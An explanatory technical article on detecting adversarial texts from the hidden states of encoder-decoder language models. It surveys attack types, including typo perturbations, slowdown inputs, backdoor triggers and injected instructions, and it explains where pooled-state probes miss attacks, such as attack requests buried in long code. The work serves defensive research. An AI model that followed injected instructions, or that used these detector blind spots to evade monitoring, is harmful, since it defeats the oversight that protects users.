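# Detecting adversarial text from hidden states in encoder-decoder language models

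## Encoder-decoder models and the inputs that attack them

An encoder-decoder language model is a neural network that turns one text into another. The encoder reads the whole input and represents each piece of it as a vector, a long list of numbers. The decoder then uses those vectors to write the output piece by piece. Translation is the classic use, and summarising is another. Like other language models, these can go badly wrong on an adversarial input, which is a text that someone wrote or altered to make a model misbehave. Detection from hidden states means trying to catch such texts by examining the vectors they produce inside the model. It relies on the guess that adversarial inputs land in different regions of the vector space from benign ones. A benign input is any text that nobody made to attack the model, even if it is odd or badly spelled.

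### One sentence through the model

To translate the French sentence "C'était en Juillet 1969" into English, a model first uses a tokenizer to split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and a lookup table to give each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through the encoder, which is a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes some information from all the other tokens, earlier and later, into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The vector a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state, or activation. If the sentence has six tokens and the model's vectors have 512 entries, the top encoder layer produces six hidden states of 512 numbers each, and the one for "Juillet" also reflects the "1969" that follows it.

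The decoder begins with nothing but a start marker. Its layers follow the pattern of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Masked self-attention lets each output position draw on the output so far and hides whatever comes later. Cross-attention then brings in the input. At output step $t$ the decoder's current state supplies a query vector $q_t$, each encoder state supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the layer computes

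$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ add up to 1 across the input tokens, and the weighted mix $c_t$ is the context vector for that step. When the decoder is about to write "July", one would expect much of the weight to sit on "Juillet". (Real models run several of these mixes side by side in each layer.) A further small network processes the result, and the top decoder state becomes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one, appends it to the output and goes round again, until it produces an end marker or hits a preset length limit.

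The encoder runs once, so its states are complete before the model generates the first output word. The decoder adds states and context vectors as it generates the output. Detectors that need a single vector per text usually average the token states into a pooled vector.

Much of the evidence on detection comes from two related designs. Encoder-only models such as BERT produce a vector for each token, and a classifier on top turns those vectors into a label such as "positive review". Decoder-only models such as the GPT family handle input and output in one stack, where each token draws only on the tokens before it. They have no cross-attention and no separate set of input vectors that draw on the whole text in both directions. Results from either design may carry over to encoder-decoder models, but they need to be tested there.

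### Where these models stand

Decoder-only models now dominate, a shift that *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the release of GPT-3. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, suspected that GPT's success had drawn researchers away from encoder-decoder models even though they still worked, so they trained both kinds from scratch at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used pretraining compute more efficiently and did far better on tasks posed with few or no examples. After instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions), the encoder-decoder models matched or beat them and ran faster. How the two compare at the largest sizes remains an open question, since 8 billion parameters is small by present standards.

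Converting a trained decoder-only model into an encoder-decoder takes less compute than training one from scratch. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) built T5Gemma this way in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*. They used the weights of Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 for both the encoder and the decoder, let the encoder attend in both directions, and added cross-attention to the decoder. The version with 2 billion parameters in each half beat the 2-billion Gemma 2 by about 7 points on average after instruction tuning, with similar compute at inference. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) converted Gemma 3 into a model that also takes images and much longer texts. After light tuning, T5Gemma 2 generally outscores the Gemma 3 model of the same nominal size, but it has more parameters, since "4B-4B" means an encoder and a decoder of 4 billion each.

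T5Gemma 2 merges the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one step, with a single set of attention weights over the input tokens and the output so far. The result mixes information from both, so detection methods that use a context vector in the older sense, drawn only from the encoder, require separating out the encoder's contribution first.

Elsewhere, the architecture is still used in some specialized areas. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) describes a 330-million-parameter encoder-decoder that runs on a laptop and changes Windows settings in response to typed requests. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that encoder-decoders were consistently better at equal compute for masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens rather than write from left to right.

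Most of the attack and detection experiments, however, used older models: T5, Google's general text-to-text model from 2019; BART, a similar model from Facebook; PEGASUS, built for summarising; and mBART, a multilingual version of BART that researchers use for translation.

### Four kinds of attack

Attackers differ in what they change and what they want to achieve. The simplest attacks change a few letters or words, so that a person still understands the text but the model's output is ruined. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, slightly misspelled three words in a French sentence about people who reinvest money in further lawsuits, and the model's entire translation was "de plus." That model was a recurrent encoder-decoder, a forerunner of the Transformer, and its translation of the clean sentence was already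 poor. The damage can also be subtler. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, replaced words in a German football report with synonyms. The English translation no longer included the word "unluckily" in its account of an own goal, and a sentiment classifier's positive score for the translation rose from 8% to 61%.

Researchers disagree about how fragile these models are. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, ran several attacks on mBART and on Marian, another Transformer translator, and found that damage to the output grew roughly in proportion to damage to the input. On this view, the model is mostly translating the damaged sentence correctly. Simple letter swaps were more effective attacks than methods that used the model's gradients to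 choose a replacement, probably because a swapped letter breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

Other edits are meant to slow the model down rather than lower the quality of its output. The decoder runs until it produces an end marker, so an input that delays the marker keeps the model generating. Feng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLMEffiChecker*, added one letter to a German word, which raised a public German-to-English translator's running time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. A tight length limit is hard to set because legitimate outputs vary a lot in length, and most of the 20,543 models they surveyed allow more than 300 steps.

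A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker has planted through the training data. The model behaves normally until the pattern appears in an input. For example, a summariser might work well on every news story except those containing a certain made-up word, for which it always returns the same sentence about the weather. The input text may not need to be damaged, because the fault is already in the model.

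Injected instructions are another kind of attack, in which the attacker writes a plain request into text that the model should only process. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) put a short instruction before trivia questions, telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. Given a question about films banned in Australia, a model that follows the instruction replies that there are none. Across the six model families they tested, two of them encoder-decoders (T5 and its instruction-tuned version FLAN-T5), the share of English-to-German outputs that passed as translations fell from 73% to 49%. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the app's Advanced mode also sometimes followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate.

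### When an attack on a text output succeeds

An attack on a classifier succeeds if a small edit that should not change the label flips it, for example from "positive" to "negative". Success is harder to judge in translation, because a sentence can have several correct translations and a changed input may call for a changed output. Michel and colleagues point out that if an edit turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", a good model should give a different translation. They count an attack as successful if it preserves the meaning of the source text but destroys that meaning in the translation.

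They put this into numbers with a similarity score $s$ between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be the original sentence and $\hat{x}$ the altered one, $y$ a human reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the model's translations of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The relative loss on the target side is

$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}\right)$$

and the success of the attack is $S = s(x, \hat{x}) + d_{tgt}$. A value above 1 means that the translation lost more than the source did. The lawsuit sentence scores 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65.

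This test is hard to pass. On the French-to-English recurrent model with whole-word tokens, swapping letters scored about 1.10 on average. Unrestricted word replacement averaged 1.00, meaning that the attack damaged the source about as much as the translation. Limiting replacements to similar words scored even lower, at 0.93. Many supposed adversarial examples in translation may therefore be sentences whose meaning the attack has changed.

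The similarity score is the weakest part of this approach. Michel and colleagues used chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, because it correlated better with human ratings than the alternatives did, but the correlation was only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. In one of their examples, they scrambled two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969" and the model returned "This is. in 1969." The output is ungrammatical and omits the month, yet the measured loss is zero because it shares enough characters with the reference, "This is from July, 1969."

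Sun and Miceli-Barone found that BLEU, the standard translation score, which counts shared words and phrases, can rank a wrong output above a correct one. A correct translation of the question about banned films scored 23, while a reply that answered the question scored 39. They replaced BLEU as the main measure with a check for whether the output ended in a question mark. This check can also mislead, because blank outputs fail it too, and they accounted for part of the apparent damage to T5 and FLAN-T5.

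This matters for detection because a detector needs labelled examples. An input is adversarial because someone altered it to attack a model, and many of these attacks fail. Detecting every altered sentence is therefore a different task from detecting only the successful attacks.

### Why look inside, and how to score a detector

The simplest detector would be a careful reader, and Raina and Gales tested this on four translation systems. For each system, they randomly drew 50 original and 50 attacked sentences. Three volunteers in total labelled the sentences as authentic or adversarial. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the volunteers scored 54% for English to Russian, 52% for English to German, 49% for German to English and 52% for Russian to English.

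The test is small, and it makes the attack look a little harder to notice than it is. Raina and Gales designed the edits to escape notice, using only synonyms and limiting how improbable the sentence could be under a language model. For German and Russian sources, the volunteers also had machine translations into English, which can hide errors. A fluent German reader would probably have noticed the wrong article in "für die Beschluss" in the football report. Scrambled letters would be much easier to spot. Still, the volunteers did hardly any better on English sentences, and people who need a translation often can't check it.

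The adversarial edits changed the model's output, so they must also have changed its hidden states, but that change may not be recognisable. A detector in use receives one text without the original for comparison, so it can only help if the hidden states of attacked texts differ from those of benign texts in some consistent way.

Such a detector usually gives each input a score, with higher meaning more suspicious, and flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose it scores three benign inputs at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two adversarial inputs at 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.4, it flags both adversarial inputs and the benign one at 0.6, so its false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it flags, is one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the detector then misses the adversarial input at 0.5.

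AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate adversarial from benign inputs without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. For example, if two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.5, and three benign inputs include one at 0.6 and two below 0.5, the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC summarizes all thresholds, two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different false positive rates at the threshold someone actually uses.

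## Which hidden states a detector reads

A model computes far more vectors than a detector can use. Suppose a model with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers turns a 100-token text into a 30-token summary. The encoder computes 1,200 hidden states, the decoder computes 360, and cross-attention adds 360 context vectors, one for each decoder layer and output step. Many detectors reduce these 1,920 vectors to one per text. This can hide an attack that is obvious in one of the original vectors, so the detector may miss it.

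### Encoder, cross-attention or decoder

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used a simple recipe that works on either half of the model. If the final encoder layer gives the $L$ input tokens the states $h_1, \dots, h_L$, and the final decoder layer gives the $T$ output tokens the states $g_1, \dots, g_T$, the two pooled vectors are

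$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

Each vector has as many entries as a single hidden state, however long the text is. Ren and colleagues wanted to flag unfamiliar texts, such as forum posts given to a news summariser, but an attack detector can use the same vectors.

The encoder vector $z$ is available before the model generates any output, so a detector can score it and reject the text before generation starts. This matters most for attacks that slow the model down, because the slowdown has already happened by the time a detector can read the whole output. Researchers have tried to catch these attacks with a classifier on encoder states.

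Neither vector adds much computation, because the model computes the underlying states anyway. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) timed both on an English-to-German test with mBART. Generating the translations took about 150 seconds. Scoring them afterwards took 2.0 seconds with encoder averages and 0.5 seconds with decoder averages. An ensemble of five models, a common way to estimate uncertainty, took 9,533 seconds.

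The decoder vector $w$ depends on the output as well as the input. If a model translates the same sentence twice and picks different words, $w$ changes but $z$ stays the same. This also makes it harder to define normal decoder states. Ren and colleagues estimated what normal states look like from human-written reference outputs, but a new text has no reference, so they had to score it using the model's own output. However, $w$ may be closer to what a user cares about. If an edit to the source leaves the translation intact, $w$ should change little, while $z$ may change whether or not the attack succeeds.

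Context vectors carry information from the encoder, but their attention weights depend on the output so far. An attack could therefore show up in them as a change in what the decoder attends to, and some work on backdoor triggers uses them for this reason.

*Hard but Robust, Easy but Sensitive* (He, Tan and Qin, 2019) found that Transformer translators are more sensitive to noise in the decoder's input than in the encoder's, though this alone does not settle which hidden states a detector should read. The experiments covered translation between English and each of German, Romanian and Chinese. BLEU fell further when the decoder's input was corrupted for all three kinds of noise tested: dropping random tokens, replacing the embeddings of random tokens with noise, and swapping neighbouring tokens. The tests used teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the correct previous words from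 a reference translation instead of its own output, so that an early mistake could not carry over into later words.

The likely reason is that the decoder depends heavily on the words it has just generated. Dropping the word just before the current one did more damage than dropping an earlier one. In a model that generates all its output words at once, the ranking reversed, and noise in the encoder's input did the most harm.

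This evidence doesn't show that an attack is easiest to see in the decoder. An attacker edits the source text of a translation model, whereas He et al. added noise to the encoder's input and the decoder's input. They also measured translation quality, not how far the hidden states moved. An experiment to test this would alter only the source text, then compare how far $z$, the context vectors and $w$ each move with how much each normally varies across benign texts.

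### Which layer

A good reason to read the final encoder layer is that cross-attention in the standard design draws on that layer alone, so any effect of the input on the output must pass through it. An anomaly in a lower layer may fade before the final layer, for example because the encoder recovers the meaning of a misspelled word. In that case the attack has probably failed. A detector meant to catch every altered text, including failed attacks, might do better with a lower layer.

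Recent work on decoder-only models has not found one best layer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the signal from a backdoor was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, somewhat later in Qwen and late in Gemma-2. Its detector therefore monitors every layer, measuring how the last token's hidden state changes from each layer to the next. *SALLIE* (2026) instead averages scores over a band of layers, for example from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model.

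One could also test every layer and keep the best, but with 24 layers and a small test set, some layer is likely to do well by luck. To guard against this, *TrajGuard* (2026) chooses its eight layers for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, using a separate set of jailbreaks that shares no prompts or templates with the test set. An encoder-decoder detector needs the same precaution, and it has two stacks of layers to search.

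### From many tokens to one vector

Averaging hidden states across tokens dilutes local changes. If an attacker changes one word in a 100-token text and only that token's state moves, by a distance of 10, the average moves by 0.1. In a real encoder, neighbouring states usually move too, because self-attention mixes information between tokens. If ten neighbours each move by 2 in the same direction as the changed token, the average moves by 0.3. If they move in different directions, their shifts partly cancel.

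Whether 0.1 is enough depends on how much the averages of benign texts vary, and that variation also shrinks as texts get longer. If token states varied independently, the variation would be inversely proportional to the square root of the length, while the effect of the edit is inversely proportional to the length. The same edit would then have half the effect, relative to the benign variation, in a text four times as long. Tokens in one text share a topic and style, so the benign variation shrinks more slowly than this, and the edit's relative effect shrinks faster.

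*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how averaging over tokens dilutes a difference between prompts in decoder-only models. When the states of two prompts differed only at the last token, the difference between their averaged states was almost exactly the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. Using the last token instead of the average raised AUROC by 0.022 for a simple probe based on class means, with the largest gain on long texts. It made no difference for a logistic probe, which learns how much weight to give each coordinate, so moderate dilution need not hurt a trained probe.

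Averaging over all tokens can fail when the text to be detected is a tiny part of a long input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a decoder-only model. One was a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, which is the same as scoring the average hidden-state vector. This probe, trained only on short texts, missed 13.69% of short attack requests and 99.13% of attack requests placed before, after or within huge amounts of code.

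The obvious remedy is to look for the highest score anywhere in the text. Kramár and colleagues tested a version of this that keeps a running average, with half the weight on the newest token, and takes its peak. With a linear probe, the share of long attacks missed fell to 1.73%, but the share of long benign prompts flagged rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. Long texts simply offer more chances for a false alarm. If a score misfires on one benign token in 100,000, a 1,000-token text has about a 1% chance of containing a misfire, and a 900,000-token text contains nine on average. (The long benign prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.)

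The selected probe averages over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long benign prompts. It also learns how much weight to give each token, but a similar probe without the windows missed 87.88% of the long attacks, so most of the gain seems to come from the windows. Inputs to translators and summarisers are usually much shorter than these prompts, so averaging over the whole input dilutes the signal of an attack less.

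Some detectors need a vector and not just a score, and they often take the maximum of each coordinate across tokens. The resulting vector may not match any token's state. For example, the token states $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ produce $(3, 4)$. Taking the maximum can also miss a change that lowers a coordinate, and the values tend to grow with the length of the text.

Sentence-level averages are a compromise. If the 100-token text consists of ten sentences of ten tokens, the edit moves the average of its own sentence by 1, and a detector can score each sentence and keep the highest score. Averaging the ten sentence vectors would reduce the shift to 0.1. An edit in one sentence can also move the averages of the others because, as *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) points out, token states already contain context from the rest of the document.

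Ren and colleagues located the unusual part of a text in another way, by scoring the text with and without each sentence and attributing the difference to that sentence. In a news article with tweets pasted into it, the tweets received positive scores, meaning they made the article look more unusual, and the main text received negative scores. The method requires a separate pass through the encoder for every sentence.

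The last token is a popular choice in decoder-only models because, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, its state draws on everything before it. In an encoder, every token's state draws on the whole text, so the last token does not have this advantage. The closest evidence comes from *EmbeddingGemma*, in which Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) trained the encoder half of an encoder-decoder model to produce one vector per text. Averaging the token states scored 53.6 across task types such as search and clustering, while the first token, the last token and a learned weighting scored between 52.6 and 53.1.

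That gap is small, and these tasks depend on a good summary of the whole text, while a detector may need to find one bad word. Finding errors in program code is perhaps a closer comparison. *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026) found that taking the maximum over encoder outputs gave an F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, only 0.0086 higher than averaging them.

A one-token edit can change the context vector substantially at a single output step, but averaging over steps dilutes the change. Suppose that 60% of the attention at one step falls on the altered token, and that the edit moves this token's value vector by 10. With the attention weights held fixed, the context vector moves by 6. If the other 29 steps are unaffected, averaging over all 30 reduces the shift to 0.2, which is a good reason for examining the steps separately in a detector that uses context vectors.

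### A direct comparison on encoder-decoder models

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested several of these choices together in an appendix. They reduced each text to one vector in eight ways, then measured the vector's Mahalanobis distance from normal training texts, which is its distance from their centre relative to their spread in each direction. mBART translated English to Russian, and its unusual inputs were speech transcripts and Reddit comments. T5 answered factual questions, and its unusual inputs were questions with the words shuffled and questions from another dataset. None of these inputs were attacks. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

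| States | Reduction over tokens | Layers | mBART: transcripts | mBART: Reddit | T5: shuffled | T5: other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Average | Last | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Encoder | Maximum | Last | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Encoder | Average | All | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Encoder | Maximum | All | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Decoder | Average | Last | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
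| Decoder | Maximum | Last | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Decoder | Average | All | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Decoder | Maximum | All | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The average of the last encoder layer is the safest choice here. It ranks first in three of the four columns and close to first in the other. The maximum is erratic. In the decoder, it helps with transcripts but does worse than guessing on Reddit comments. The 0.13 means the detector usually rated the transcripts as more normal than normal text. Reversing the score would give 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples.

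I would not generalise from this result to attacks or to the choice of layer. Shuffling a question or changing its source affects most of the tokens, so an average detects it well, whereas an attacker may change a single word. "All layers" here means one average over every layer, so the comparison does not show how a particular middle layer would do. The encoder's advantage may also depend on the task. T5's answers in this test were only a few tokens long, which leaves little to average in the decoder, and Ren and colleagues found decoder vectors generally better for summarising.

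### Coordinates with extreme values

A few coordinates of a hidden state can be large enough to dominate the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in LLaMA2-7B's hidden states for a short text were extremely large, and that such values are often several orders of magnitude above the median. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to another. Their size varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

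Averaging over tokens turns such a value into a measure of text length. Suppose that in every text one coordinate is 8,000 at the first token and close to zero elsewhere. Its average is about 400 in a 20-token text and 80 in a 100-token text. The Euclidean distance between the two pooled vectors is then at least about 320, even if nothing else differs, and an edit that moves the average by 0.1 barely changes it. If an attack also adds words, a detector may seem to detect the attack when it is only responding to length.

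These measurements come from decoder-only models, but encoders have a related problem. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found far more outlier dimensions (its term for coordinates with unusually high variance) in encoder-only models such as BERT than in the decoder-only models it studied. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART need to be checked separately.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) notes that massive activations appear mainly in middle layers, and it reports none in the last layer of the decoder-only models it examined. The layers with the largest values dominate a plain average, which might be part of the reason that averaging over all layers often hurt in the mBART and T5 tests, though this is only a guess.

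A few oversized coordinates can distort cosine similarity as well as ordinary distance. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, but a few large coordinates can determine the direction too. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed such coordinates from the outputs of nineteen text encoders and found that they caused the performance gap between cosine similarity and rank-based measures.

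A better remedy is to divide each coordinate by its usual standard deviation. A shift of 50 then counts as half a standard deviation in a coordinate that normally varies by 100, while a shift of 0.1 counts as five in one that normally varies by 0.02. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* uses this scaling, and found that the most informative anomalies were in coordinates that barely move on clean inputs. Extreme coordinates are still linked to text length after scaling, so a fair test also needs benign and adversarial texts of similar length.

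## Plots of hidden states and what they can show

Suppose a researcher has attacked 500 input sentences for a translation model and has one pooled vector for each original and each attacked version. Each vector has 768 coordinates, too many to plot directly. Dimension reduction turns each vector into two numbers, so each text can be plotted as a dot. The researcher can then colour the benign and adversarial dots differently and look for a gap between them. Any two-dimensional plot of such data loses most of the information, and the common methods lose different parts of it.

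### From hundreds of dimensions to two

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common methods. It subtracts the average vector $\mu$ from every vector, then finds the direction $u_1$ in which the resulting cloud is most spread out. This is the first principal component. The second, $u_2$, is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A text with vector $x$ appears on the page at

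$$\big(u_1 \cdot (x-\mu),\ u_2 \cdot (x-\mu)\big)$$

A PCA plot can show points closer together than they are in the full space, but never farther apart. A gap between two groups on the plot is therefore also a gap in the full space, although the cause may be something other than the attack. PCA also gives a fixed formula for placing points, so a researcher can add a new text without moving the others.

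A PCA plot can hide structure because it shows only the first two components. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components captured only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot was a fuzzy cloud. t-SNE and UMAP plots showed clusters for topics such as mathematics and video games.

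t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) mostly ignores long distances and keeps close neighbours together. For each text $i$, it first converts distances into probabilities, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for distant texts:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to match it. Texts in sparse regions therefore get a wider reach. Combining the two directions gives one value per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of texts. The algorithm then gives every text a position $y_i$ on the page and computes closeness there with a different formula:

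$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch $\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Neighbours that end up far apart add a lot to this sum, while distant texts that end up close together add little. Different starting positions can lead to different final arrangements.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also starts from each text's nearest neighbours. de Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as systems of forces, in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters look tighter and more distinct. Adding a new text to a finished plot is not straightforward with either method.

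The distances between clusters on these plots do not reliably reflect distances in the full hidden-state space. Two clusters on opposite sides of a plot may be no further apart in that space than two that nearly touch. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often interpret the plotted distances anyway.

### Hidden gaps and exaggerated gaps

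Classes that overlap completely on the first two principal components can be perfectly separate on the third. For example, four benign texts could have the vectors $(10, 5, -1)$, $(10, -5, -1)$, $(-10, 5, -1)$ and $(-10, -5, -1)$, and four adversarial texts could have the same first two coordinates but $+1$ as the third. The first coordinate might reflect topic, the second length, and the third whatever the attack changes.

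The variances of the three coordinates are 100, 25 and 1, so the first two principal components are the first two coordinates. The plot shows four dots, each an adversarial text exactly on top of a benign one. It leaves out the third coordinate, whose sign identifies every adversarial text. A plot can therefore capture 125/126 of the variance, or 99.2%, and still miss the difference that matters. De Bodt and colleagues found something similar in real data when they plotted human genomes: one group overlapped others on the first two components but separated from them on the third.

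t-SNE and UMAP can make the opposite mistake. *DRtool* (2025) warns that their plots often show clusters when the data has none. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, traced part of the problem to the formula for $p_{j|i}$. If every squared distance grows by the same constant $C$, the top and bottom of the fraction both shrink by the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out. The plot stays the same.

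For example, suppose texts form two groups, and are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart across groups. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes 1 and 9 into 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. Texts in different groups were three times as far apart as texts in the same group, and are now only about 4% farther apart, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues did this with real data on 2,638 cells, and produced an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters and essentially the same t-SNE plot. UMAP's plots of the two datasets also looked alike, apart from the positions of the clusters.

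Hidden states could easily behave like the second set of distances. Random variation in hundreds of coordinates unrelated to an attack adds a similar amount to every squared distance. It can be useful that t-SNE ignores this amount, because a trained probe may also learn to ignore those coordinates and separate the classes well. But the same gap would be tiny for a detector based on plain distance. A researcher can't tell from the t-SNE plot which of these detectors will work.

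t-SNE also hides outliers. The probabilities $p_{j|i}$ add up to 1 for every text, however far away its neighbours are, so even an extreme outlier ends up near something. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. An adversarial text far from all normal text would be an easy catch for a distance-based detector, and it might look quite ordinary on a t-SNE plot.

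*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) includes an early plot of backdoored text vectors, with a similar warning. The researchers planted 32 backdoors in the CLIP text encoder, an encoder-only model that guides the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each trigger, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one, made the encoder treat the prompt as a different description chosen by the attacker. On the t-SNE plot, 100 prompts with triggers formed neat clusters away from 1,000 clean prompts.

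Struppek and colleagues cautioned that a t-SNE plot might give a false impression that triggered prompts are separated from clean ones. The backdoor sends every prompt with the same trigger to nearly the same point, and t-SNE draws such a dense spot as a separate cluster even if it lies among clean prompts. The backdoor's target is an ordinary description, so a single triggered prompt's vector may look normal. The cluster is obvious only to someone who has collected many prompts with the same trigger.

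### Density curves

A density curve is a smoothed histogram of one number per text, such as the text's position along a principal component or its score from a detector. Each text contributes a small bump at its value, and the bumps add up to the curve. The horizontal axis measures a defined quantity, unlike the axes of a t-SNE plot. Drawing separate curves for benign and adversarial texts shows how much of each group would fall on either side of a threshold.

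Suppose benign and adversarial scores follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 flags 16% of benign texts and misses 16% of adversarial ones. Raising it to 2 lowers the false positive rate to 2.3% but misses half of the adversarial texts. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases, even though the curves overlap considerably.

In a density plot, the width of the bump drawn around each value affects the curve's shape. Narrow bumps create peaks out of a few chance values, and wide ones can merge two real peaks. Each curve also usually has the same total area, so ten attacks can look as common as 10,000 benign texts.

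A more serious problem arises when a researcher uses the labels to choose the direction. With 100 texts and 768 coordinates, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. The curves will then show two distinct peaks, but these are not evidence that the hidden states differ between the classes. To avoid this, the researcher should choose the direction on one set of texts and draw the curves from another.

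### What plots of language models have shown

Early plots of hidden states mainly showed how a model processes a single text. *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020) used PCA to plot the state of each token after every layer of BERT, an encoder-only model, as it answered questions. The clusters of tokens were more blurred when the model was less confident. VisBERT fits PCA again for each text and layer, so a dot can move between layers simply because the axes have changed. Users could type in adversarial examples, but van Aken and colleagues did not test whether the plots could be used to detect them.

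Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, compared plots with classifiers on decoder-only models. They took the last token's hidden state at each layer for openly harmful and ordinary questions. In chat models, t-SNE plots usually showed a clear boundary between the two groups only after 8 or 9 layers. In base models, which lack the chat models' safety training, the plots separated the groups poorly.

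Simple classifiers did much better on the same kind of data. A linear classifier and a small neural network both passed 95% accuracy within the first few layers, in both base and chat models. The early layers therefore carried plenty of information about whether a question was harmful, which someone relying on the plots would have missed.

The classifiers may have distinguished harmful questions from ordinary ones partly by who wrote them. The harmful questions came from three published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same classifiers to tell GPT-4's harmless questions from Claude's, the classifiers averaged about 95% accuracy, even though the topics were very similar. GPT-4's questions were shorter, averaging 9.8 tokens against 13.9 for Claude's, which might explain some of this accuracy. The t-SNE plots also left out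 jailbreaks, which may be harder to distinguish from ordinary requests.

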